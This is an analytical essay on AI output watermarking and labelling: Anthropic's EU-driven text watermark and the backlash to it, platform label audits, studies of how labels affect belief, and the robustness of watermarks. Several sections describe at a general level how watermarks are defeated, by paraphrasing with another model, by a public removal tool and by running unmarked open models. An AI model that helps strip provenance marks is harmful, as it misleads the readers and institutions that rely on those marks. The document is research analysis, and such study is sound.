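Legal commentators have been fairly sympathetic to Anthropic. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, calls its approach a good-faith effort to comply, reasonably effective and commercially practical. She points out that the Act neither requires nor forbids marking text that AI has only lightly edited. She argues that marks would be almost useless for alerting readers if they were lawful only on text written entirely by AI. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector.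 It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, thinks Anthropic went further than the law seems to require, though for more understandable reasons than some critics allow. He blames the law, which in his view addresses a threat that never really materialised and burdens people who use AI properly.

### The reaction in August 2026

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement. Nemecek and colleagues believe the argument was the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarks. Apart from the complaints about code quality and secret tracking, the objections concerned the integrity of the text, who controls the detector, and people's reputations.

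Gruber (2026) objected on principle in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He wrote that "it's unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" for the sake of hidden clues about where text came from. The tests on open models found no measurable harm to prose and a small loss in code on one of the two models. Gruber's standard allows no loss at all, and no experiment could show that it had been met, because a test can only show that any effect is too small to measure.

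Gruber had a stronger case against how Anthropic announced the watermark. On the original help page, Anthropic said the watermark was "imperceptible" and did not affect quality, but didn't explain how it worked. Gruber guessed that it used hidden characters. Anthropic didn't explain the method until 14 August, several days into the argument.

The investor Bill Gurley, quoted by The Next Web, feared that Anthropic would act as "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if nobody else had a detector. Anthropic replied that it would offer a free public detection service, but by early December it had not opened it to the public.

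Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was concerned about data retention and people's right to private thoughts without "a digital trail". This concern applies more to stored conversations than to watermarks. A Stanford review cited by The Next Web found that six large American AI developers all used customers' chats for training by default, and that some kept them indefinitely.

Many people feared for their reputations. Edwards describes small businesses and fiction writers who worried that a mark would label their work as wholly AI-made when they had used Claude for only part of it. She thinks the problem is mainly what other people infer from a mark, since Anthropic had been open about the limits. She advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude, even for part of their work.

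The announcement also had defenders, including Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company, who argued that audiences should be able to tell whether words reflect a person's own thinking.

In the first week, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider. One of the four Business Insider interviewed, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had a plan costing at least $100 a month. He feared that a mark would remain on original writing he had only asked Claude to translate, spell-check or lightly summarise, which could cause trouble in workplaces with strict rules on AI. He was moving to other products, including Grok, whose developer, xAI, has not signed the Code.

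Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. The company has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only a few days. But dozens of posts are also weak evidence that many customers were leaving a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. Neither the statement nor the number of posts measures how many people decided not to subscribe.

The untested removal tool has 10,000 stars on GitHub. Stars work much like bookmarks, so they show interest in removing the watermark but don't measure how many people removed it. According to Edwards, the tool's developer said he did not want to enable fraud and simply disliked Anthropic's method. He preferred C2PA metadata, although copying and pasting removes it.

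Edwards and Masnick noticed that Google had been doing much the same for about two years without a comparable outcry. Nemecek and colleagues argue that people reacted as they did to Claude's watermark because they had no way to check Anthropic's assurances and so assumed the worst. That can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders could not check Google's assurances either.

A more likely difference is that Anthropic promised a detector. A mark has no consequences for the person who used the AI until someone else can read it. Claude's users learned at the same time that their text carried a mark and that regulators, schools and the press would be able to find it. Many of them also use Claude for paid work, including programming, where a client might object.

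### The cost of marking alone

Willison thought watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only AI that could write well. Since several companies sell capable models, a student determined to cheat can choose one that doesn't watermark its text. A company that does watermark then loses a customer, and the teacher still receives an unmarked essay.

A simple model shows why this can stop every company from marking. Suppose two similar companies each decide whether to mark their text. A company that marks gains a benefit worth 1, such as goodwill and cleaner training data. If only one marks, it loses business worth 3 to the other. The table gives the first company's result in each case.

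| | The rival marks | The rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company marks | 1 | −2 |
| The company doesn't mark | 3 | 0 |

The company is better off not marking, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so neither marks and both get 0, although both would get 1 if they both marked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty worth more than 2 for not marking would solve it. A company would also mark without any law if marking alone lost it customers worth less than 1.

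The numbers are invented, but the model helps explain the companies' decisions. OpenAI had survey evidence that the loss could be large. Google could expect a small loss, because nobody outside the company could use the watermark against Gemini's users.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Nearly 30% of the surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less, but not necessarily that they would leave. If each of them cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by only about 3%. People also don't always do what they tell a survey. Claude is a better test, because Anthropic started marking text two months before OpenAI did. In August, The Next Web described Anthropic as the one lab "carrying the friction alone". If Anthropic's statement about cancellations is accurate, the immediate loss was small, and the risk was probably lower than OpenAI's survey suggested.

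### How far the law changed the incentives

EU rules seem to have been decisive in getting two of the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to mark text. OpenAI had a watermark ready for about three years before it released one, in the EU only, two months after the rules took effect. Anthropic cites the same rules as its reason for marking text. Google was already marking text before the rules applied.

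The evidence is weaker for pictures. OpenAI and Google were marking them before August 2026, and neither met resistance like that from Claude's users. People often use AI text in work they present as their own, so a hidden mark may seem more threatening in text than in a picture made for fun.

A fine alone might not be enough to change a company's decision. The maximum for a large developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company expected marking to cost it 1% of turnover, the fine would outweigh that loss only if the company thought the chance of receiving the maximum was above one in three. But regulators can also order a company to stop offering a system, and losing the European market would cost far more.

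The law removes much of the disadvantage of marking text, but only where it applies. In France, ChatGPT and Claude are both supposed to mark their text. In the United States, Claude marks its text and ChatGPT by default does not, so an American who wants unmarked text can switch to ChatGPT without learning how to remove a mark. OpenAI's 2023 survey asked about the same situation, except that OpenAI was the company marking its text.

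Europeans have alternatives too. The Next Web notes that open models make watermarking close to unenforceable, because whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to apply the watermark. 凤凰网's headline mentions that some of Claude's users were considering Chinese models. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot in the EU has the same duty as Anthropic, but that duty helps little in practice when people run the model on their own computers.

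### Does obeying the law count as keeping a promise?

In the 2023 White House pledges, the three companies promised to mark only audio and visual content, so OpenAI did not break its pledge by withholding its text watermark. All three have since signed the EU's Code, which includes a specific commitment to mark text.

Signing the Code was voluntary, but marking text was mandatory. Arguably, a company that promised to mark its output keeps that promise by doing so, whatever its motives. The White House pledges support this view, because the companies meant them to last only until regulation took over. Marked text is also just as useful to the person who receives it if the company was reluctant to mark it.

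But people also look to safety commitments for evidence of how a company will behave when nobody can force it. Compliance with a legal duty provides little such evidence, because a company that didn't care about provenance would have the same reason to comply. A company's conduct where the law doesn't apply is better evidence.

By that test, Google's record on text is the longest, though a watermark that outsiders can't detect places little burden on the company. OpenAI accepted marks on images and audio in all regions, but outside the EU it lets customers choose whether to mark text. That could reflect a commercial worry or a sincere belief that text watermarks harm some honest users. The reasons it gave publicly in 2024 fit the second explanation.

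Anthropic does the most beyond the EU, and it kept marking text worldwide after users protested. But it presents the global scope as technically necessary and has not promised to maintain it. If it finds a durable way to separate out European users, it could stop marking text everywhere else without contradicting anything it has said.

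## Do marks help people judge what they see and read?

AFP found the watermark in Weber's picture of Maduro by running a detector, which few people do while scrolling through a feed. A mark helps everyone else only if the platform keeps it, reads it and shows a label. People then have to notice the label and draw the right conclusion from it.

### Do platforms keep the marks and show them?

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file held a Content Credential and posted it on eight social platforms. All eight removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube labeled the video, and it put the label, "Altered or synthetic content", in a description that viewers had to click to open.

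One clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate reliably. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, help run the coalition behind the standard. TikTok and LinkedIn had said a year earlier that they would use it to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit that autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

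Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved by March 2026, when the publication posted more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that many of the remaining failures occurred because most platforms looked for only some of the records that the tools used to mark content as AI-made. Meta's generator used a field from IPTC's older photo standard, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA.

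| Platform | AI content it labelled | Metadata it appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About 33% | Unclear, but not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA |

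More durable marks would not fix this, because many files still held their records when they reached the platform. IPTC recommends that developers write both kinds of metadata, which would take little effort. The audits also tested an easy case, since the testers posted files straight from the generator and did not try to hide their origin.

Both audits took place before the EU's marking rules applied, and those rules don't oblige platforms to keep marks. California's governor signed a law in October 2025 that requires large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available". *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that YouTube has since made its labels more prominent and begun labelling some undisclosed AI content automatically. In October 2026 it extended labels to AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). Repeating the audit would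 show how much difference the new systems make.

Platforms also ask users to disclose realistic AI content, but advertisers seldom seem to do so. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes a count by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. Resemble's classifier can make mistakes, but with only two disclosures among 3,379 flagged files, moderate errors would hardly change the conclusion. The count doesn't show how many of the files carried a mark.

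### Do people notice?

Some labels are hard to find. To see Facebook's label on a short video, a viewer has to open the post's menu and select "AI info", according to Digital Camera World's *Social feeds are being flooded by AI fakes*.

People also miss labels in plain view. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the picture, and some said they had not noticed the banner at first. People would probably miss labels more often in a busy feed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 social media users from the EU and the United States. Many had never noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already had them.

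People who suspect a fake may ask a chatbot. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three leading chatbots on Sora videos for NewsGuard. Without the visible Sora logo, the chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-made in 78% to 95% of prompts. With the logo, Gemini recognised every video, while ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%, according to The Decoder. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. The chatbots evidently relied on the logo, which is the easiest mark to remove. The test dates from January 2026, months before Google opened its detector to the public.

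### What labels do to belief, sharing and trust

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post, labeled or unlabeled, with an AI-made picture that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw this label would be at about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw no label. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23.

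The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimates were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, small enough to be chance. The review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that other studies have found much the same for engagement in general. More detailed labels don't seem to change this. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a small experiment with 105 people, users found longer labels more transparent but engaged no differently. TikTok has turned to teaching its users about AI content, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026).

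Every post in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. On real platforms, a label may also appear beside a true claim, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested all four combinations of true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures. Their 1,354 participants, half from the EU and half from the United States, rated whether each claim was true. A control group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

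| | AI-made picture | Human-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | People believed it less | No clear change |
| False claim | People believed it less | People believed it more |

Only one of these changes was intended, and it was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when they saw a label and 82.1% of the time when they didn't. The other two changes made people's judgements worse. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true.

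To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well each person separated true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that the person accepted, F is the share of false claims they accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning towards either answer would get about 59% of claims right without labels and 58% with them.

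This drop is tiny and barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall. The result also depends on the mix of posts. True news stories with realistic AI pictures are still rare, and the researchers had to create that group by rewriting the captions of false posts. In a feed where nearly all labelled pictures came with false claims, the same shortcut would work much better.

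*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Here too, labels lowered belief even when the claims were true. They also made people less willing to share the posts, unlike in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. All these studies asked people what they would do, and their answers may be a poor guide to what they actually do.

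Whether people believe a picture is AI-made affects their trust in its source more than a label does. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI picture. Afterwards, people remembered poorly where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Labels reduced this loss of trust slightly but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the picture's origin. The researchers could randomly assign pictures but not beliefs, so the gap may partly reflect that people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its photographs.

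### What people conclude from a missing label

Platforms label only some AI content, so a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real, though people may still treat it as good evidence. Psychologists have found a similar "implied truth effect" in fact-checking, where people believe headlines without a warning more when other headlines carry one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that the effect persists even when participants are told how the labelling policy works.

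In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this for AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures had labels. People rated whether each event had really taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

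The "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations). Unlabelled pictures gained 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). The gain was clear only for real photographs (0.024), which it is good for people to believe more. Unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which could be chance.

Whether labels reduce belief in AI pictures overall depends on how many of them the platform labels. Let c be the share that carry a label. If unlabelled AI pictures gain as much as unlabelled pictures in general, the average change in the rating of an AI picture is

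−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c)

The labels' average effect is zero when c, the share of AI pictures that are labelled, is about 17%. Below that, labels make AI pictures more believable on average. With the smaller estimate of 0.011, the break-even point is about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's images in March 2026, so its labels may have had no effect on average. At TikTok's rate of about one third, labels would have roughly a fifth of the effect of complete labelling.

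These figures are only a rough guide. Half of the AI pictures in the experiment had labels, and people who rarely see a label may conclude less from its absence. The participants were also young, averaging 31 years old. But the larger experiments with 11,044 people also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, so the effect itself is fairly well supported for pictures. The evidence is weaker for text, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines.

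### Do labels blur "AI-made" and "misleading"?

Germani and Spitale argue that "AI-generated" labels encourage people to confuse how something was made with whether it is true. In their view, a message is disinformation if it is intended to deceive, and people can deceive without AI or use AI to explain a medical question accurately. They fear that labels will deter health communicators and teachers from using helpful tools. Labels may also discourage some careless deception, but Germani and Spitale think the resulting false confidence and unfair suspicion outweigh that benefit.

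Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment said that the "AI-generated" label had at least somewhat helped them tell whether the content was true, although it described only how the image was made. In a German experiment, a "Misleading" label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as an "AI-generated" label did. But the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the result shows only that adding the warning made almost no difference.

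People seem to distinguish somewhat between content that is made by AI and content that is misleading. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief nearly twice as much as "AI-generated", and it also reduced people's willingness to share. In the second experiment, the label that lowered belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations, described the picture as both AI-made and potentially misleading.

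It is sometimes reasonable to doubt a claim because its picture is AI-made. People offer a photograph as evidence that something happened, and an AI-made picture can't provide that evidence. Germani and Spitale's objection is stronger for text, because readers can usually assess an argument or check a fact without knowing who wrote it.

A platform that wants to discourage the spread of false claims would do better to warn people about the claims themselves than to label posts as AI-generated. Software can read a mark and add that label to millions of posts, but the mark contains no information about whether a post is misleading. Somebody has to check the claim, which is slow and often contentious.

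### Marking real recordings instead

People can also dismiss real recordings as fake, as social media users did with a genuine video of Netanyahu. Marks on AI output could not have proved them wrong, because a recording without a mark may still be fake.

Doubting real content may be a more common mistake than believing fake content. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey were generally more inclined to call claims false than true. The researchers also cite Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms also certify authentic content. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos when the C2PA metadata supports it.

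A camera that signs its recordings gives the photographer positive evidence to show a sceptic. A journalist with a real photograph also has a reason to keep the signature, whereas someone who posts a fake has a reason to strip its mark. If a platform removes the signature, a watermark or fingerprint may still lead back to the signed record.

For disputed news footage, signed camera metadata is therefore more useful than marks on AI output. It still depends on platforms keeping the metadata, and all eight in the Washington Post's test removed it from the file. A signature also can't show that a caption is accurate or that nobody staged the scene. Someone could even get a valid signature for an AI picture by photographing it on a screen with a signing camera.

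Certification could also create a new version of the missing-label problem. If news agencies' pictures carry a camera label, people may start to doubt a witness whose old phone can't add one. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that the "potential dystopia" is one in which people must mistrust all content until someone proves it real.

There is little evidence on how people respond to such labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which participants saw indicators similar to Content Credentials and confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the content. The experiments on AI labels don't show whether a camera label would persuade someone who already believes a real video is fake.

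### Labels on text, and watermarks nobody sees

Experiments with text have produced mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) had the best sample, 3,861 people chosen at random to represent the British population. Those who saw a news article labeled "AI-generated" thought the article was less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

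Lin and Zhang got a more worrying result with 433 people who read posts about science. The label made correct posts seem less credible and, as The Debrief reports, false posts seem more credible. The result for false posts conflicts with the picture experiments, where labels lowered belief in false claims, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Labels may not make arguments any less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most people believed the label. Responding this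 way is reasonable if the arguments were sound, but it also means that a label would give little protection against a persuasive campaign written by AI.

Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and said that an AI had written some of them. This lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. As AI text becomes more common, the loss of trust caused by a label could grow or shrink, depending on whether people still expect most writing to be human.

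All these experiments tested visible labels, not hidden text watermarks, which most readers have no way to check. Almost nobody who reads a marked email or article will learn of the watermark unless a school, newsroom or platform with access to a detector tells them. Text watermarks therefore probably have almost no direct effect on most readers' judgement.

The effect on people who have access to a detector is unknown. A teacher or editor would see a detector's result, perhaps an inconclusive one, instead of a plain label. The picture experiments suggest that they are likely to distrust accurate text because it carries a mark and to trust unmarked text too much. The second mistake could be especially common with text, because light editing can often hide the watermark. Researchers could test this by giving editors real detector results for a mix of accurate and inaccurate articles and measuring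 whether they catch more errors than editors who see no results.

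## Is a mark that can be removed better than none?

A determined person can remove any watermark now in use, and text watermarks often fail after modest editing. Some critics conclude that marking does little for safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who do the most harm will remove the marks or use models that never add them.
2. The marks that remain will therefore be mostly on content from people with nothing to hide.
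3. Marking still has costs, and it may lead people to trust unmarked content too much.
4. So marking doesn't make the public safer.

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that states can develop their own AI models, and that a state's disinformation campaign is "unlikely to be so polite as to watermark its output". Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that even tiny models running on a personal computer can reword text well enough to remove a watermark. In 2024, when fewer companies watermarked their text, Willison made a similar point about students who cheat.

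Others stress the drawbacks, which Masnick expects to affect mainly people who use AI properly. Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* of false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, calls mandatory labelling unreasonable and ineffective and would rather build trust in digital content as a whole.

The conclusion also requires assuming that marks can help only by exposing people who want to hide. Whether that is true depends on who is using the AI.

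### Four kinds of user

Some people carelessly share AI-made pictures without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps without knowing that the pictures are AI-made. They have no reason to remove a watermark, so it only has to survive ordinary handling. EFF accepts that watermarks may be useful for such reshared content.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested how well four published watermarks survive routine changes. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unmarked items, then applied the same changes to about 500 marked and 500 unmarked items.

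| Watermark | Change | Detected before | Detected after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal (pictures) | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| VideoSeal (video) | Faster playback | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| VideoSeal (video) | Added noise | 100% | 97.8% | 1.4% |
| AudioSeal (sound) | Added noise | 100% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| AudioSeal (sound) | Faster playback | 100% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
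| SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| SynthID-Text | Summary | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |

For pictures and video, then, a careless poster will usually leave the watermark intact. The critics are right that these marks mostly identify content from people who aren't hiding anything, but identifying it can still be useful. One man made the fake photograph of Maduro's arrest, and thousands of others spread it. A warning would have helped the people who saw those posts, whatever the posters intended.

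A spam operation publishes in bulk and cares about the cost of each item. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that even skilled attackers would find it complicated to disable watermarks at scale. In their view, a mark can be useful by adding cost or delay, even if it can be removed.

This is plausible for video, where processing every file takes time and computing power. It is much less plausible for text, because a script can have a small model reword every item. The paraphrases in the table came from an openly available model.

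A spam operation, however, produces many posts, and Fernandez (2025) notes in his thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, that a platform can combine evidence from many posts by one account. Suppose rewording leaves each post with an average z-score of 0.4, far too low to count as a detection. Combining 100 posts of equal length raises the expected score to 0.4 × √100 = 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for a single text. This works only if all the posts were marked with the same key and the platform knows that they belong together. A careful operation would use many accounts, or a model that doesn't mark its output.

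A fraudster has a few targets and a lot to gain from each, so removing a mark is worth some effort. Suppose the fraudster clones someone's voice and phones a relative of theirs to ask for money. The relative is unlikely to run a detector during the call, so even a perfect watermark would not help in time. It might help a bank or the police afterwards, if they had a recording and the fraudster hadn't removed the watermark. Srinivasan likewise expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

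**A state-run influence campaign** can afford to run its own models, as both critics and defenders of watermarking agree. Fernandez writes that most criminal organisations and countries at war can now train generative models, and that the outputs will carry neither watermarks nor metadata. A campaign that used a commercial chatbot for convenience might leave marks behind, but nobody could rely on that.

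So the claim that the worst offenders will escape is largely right about fraudsters and states, partly right about spammers, and irrelevant to careless sharing. How much it weakens the case for marking depends on each group's share of the total harm, which neither side has measured.

### Models that anyone can download

Even someone who can't remove a watermark may be able to avoid one. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released this way in 2022, came with a watermark. Fernandez says that users could turn it off by changing one line of the source code.

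Developers can make a watermark harder to remove by building it into the model's weights. Fernandez and colleagues did this for pictures with Stable Signature. They retrained the part of the generator that produces the final picture, so every picture is marked and there is no separate watermarking step to delete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* describes similar research on open text models, in which the watermark survived some editing. But developers can publish models that don't mark their output, and people already have copies of older models that don't. Someone with the weights can also train the model further, which may weaken the mark.

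Nemecek and colleagues point out that the AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover the duty to mark AI output. A company that offers a chatbot based on an open model in the EU must therefore mark the chatbot's output. Fernandez thinks regulators still need to settle whether the person who uploads an open model or the site that hosts it is responsible for the model itself.

Even if every company complies, the marks may be hard to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own key. Someone with a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. The errors would also add up. If each detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked post is

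1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A shared key or detector would avoid this. Goedecke thought providers might all adopt the same SynthID setup, which would make a single public checker possible. However, a shared key would be more valuable to a forger, and more people would have to keep it secret.

Text often passes through more than one model, and Nemecek and colleagues tested how this affects watermarks. One open model, Gemma, wrote answers watermarked with SynthID-Text. A second, Qwen, then paraphrased them with its own green-list watermark either on or off. The SynthID detector found 82% of the watermarked answers before paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of about 1%, and 5% to 7% afterwards. When Qwen's watermark was on, the detector for that watermark found 43% of the paraphrases.

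If every model that writes or rewrites a text marks it, a reader can sometimes learn that an AI chose the words, but not which AI wrote the first version. If the last model doesn't mark its text, that removes nearly all the evidence.

*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues that watermarks will be "effectively useless" unless the vast majority of providers and users adopt them. Adoption on that scale would require an international agreement, and small countries could attract AI companies by staying out of it.

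That is too strong, because a positive result means much the same however many other models are unmarked. It is negative results that depend on coverage. Let a be the share of pictures in a feed that are AI-made, and c the share of those that carry a detectable mark. Ignoring false positives, the chance that a picture without a mark is real is

(1 − a) / (1 − ac)

Suppose half the pictures are AI-made. If half of those carry a mark, an unmarked picture has a 67% chance of being real. That chance rises to 91% if 90% of AI-made pictures are marked, and to 99% if 99% are. Ziv's worry about false confidence is therefore justified as long as models that don't watermark their output are common, and better watermarks alone would not solve the problem.

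### "Keep honest people honest"

In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez, Level and Furon think the debate wrongly concentrates on robustness, which they call "not truly problematic". They consider it more important to ask how people should use and trust a detector's results, and how different companies' systems can work together.

In his thesis, Fernandez accepts that skilled attackers can remove watermarks. He says the goal is instead to deter 99% of the population by making removal complicated, deliberate and possibly illegal. His model is digital rights management, the copy protection that film studios defended as a way to "keep honest people honest".

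He also tested watermarks against the alternatives. With half of each image cropped away, watermarking identified about eight times as many pictures as fingerprinting. It also matched the detection rate of software that looks for traces of AI generation, with a false positive rate ten million times lower. If the alternatives are worse, the fact that some people can remove a watermark is a weak reason to reject it.

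The argument holds up well for pictures and video. Removing a watermark from them takes some knowledge, and many people who try may fail.

The argument is weaker for text, because a student can easily remove a mark by asking another chatbot to reword an essay. Fernandez gives no evidence for the 99% figure, and Fernandez, Level and Furon wrote before any company had published figures like OpenAI's for textGrain. In a later talk, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*, Fernandez (2026) distinguished robustness to ordinary processing from security against people who want to remove, read or forge a mark. A watermark can be robust without being secure, and deterring most people requires some of both.

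Susser and colleagues treat copy protection as a cautionary tale, because software that blocks copying in advance can't determine whether a particular use is fair. A platform that automatically removed every marked post would have the same problem.

Fernandez is right that a robust mark achieves nothing if nobody looks for it. His example is the company Suno, whose AI-made music carried a watermark that no platform checked for when he wrote in early 2025. Slow detection can also be an obstacle. In his 2026 talk, he said one kind of image watermark takes about ten seconds per picture to detect, which makes it impossible to use across Facebook and Instagram.

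### Measuring AI content in bulk

Susser and colleagues would ask how much AI content there is instead of whether a particular item is AI-made. They compare this to testing wastewater for a virus, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who is ill. A university could learn how common AI-written essays are and change its assignments. A music service could measure how much of each genre is AI-made.

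They also mention that the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unreviewed surveys and position papers in computer science because AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its moderators. arXiv based this decision on a rough judgement of the trend, which watermarks could have helped it measure.

Susser and colleagues don't work through an estimate, but the calculation is simple. Let p be the share of items that carry a mark, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share that the detector flags is

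q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector flags 1,680. The estimated share of marked essays is (0.168 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 20%, or 2,000 essays. About 80 of the 1,680 flagged essays are false alarms, but the university doesn't need to know which ones to make this estimate.

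A much weaker detector would also work. If it had the same false positive rate but found only 39% of marked essays, as in Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday's test, it would flag 860 essays, and the formula would again give 20%. The margin of error from sampling would grow only from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. So a university could still estimate the share of marked essays fairly well with a watermark that is far too weak for judging one student.

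The method depends on knowing t and f for the texts that people actually submit. Susser and colleagues say that watermarks are largely calibrated by design, because developers control both the marking and the detection. That is true of text fresh from the model, but not of edited text, as Nemecek and colleagues' figures show. Suppose the university assumes the rates for unedited text, 86.6% and 1%:

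- **Everyone paraphrases.** If 20% of the essays carried a mark and an AI then paraphrased every essay, the detector would flag only 3.2% of them. The university would estimate that 2.6% were marked.
- **Every text is a summary.** If none carried a mark, the detector would still flag 27.5%, and the university would estimate that 31% were marked. The summaries are probably short enough for the scores to vary widely by chance.

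Knowing the correct rates would fix the first estimate but not the second. For summaries, the detection rate and the false positive rate are only 5.4 points apart, and dividing by such a small difference magnifies chance fluctuations. With 10,000 texts, 20% of them marked, the margin of error would be about 16 points.

These are extreme cases, since people don't all edit in the same way. But smaller errors also matter when marked texts are rare. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated detectors on 500 examples and found that the false positive rate was typically 0.4 to 0.5 points off its 1% target. If the true rate were 1.5%, the university's first detector would still give a good estimate when 20% of essays were marked (20.5%), but when only 1% were marked, it would give an estimate of 1.6%.

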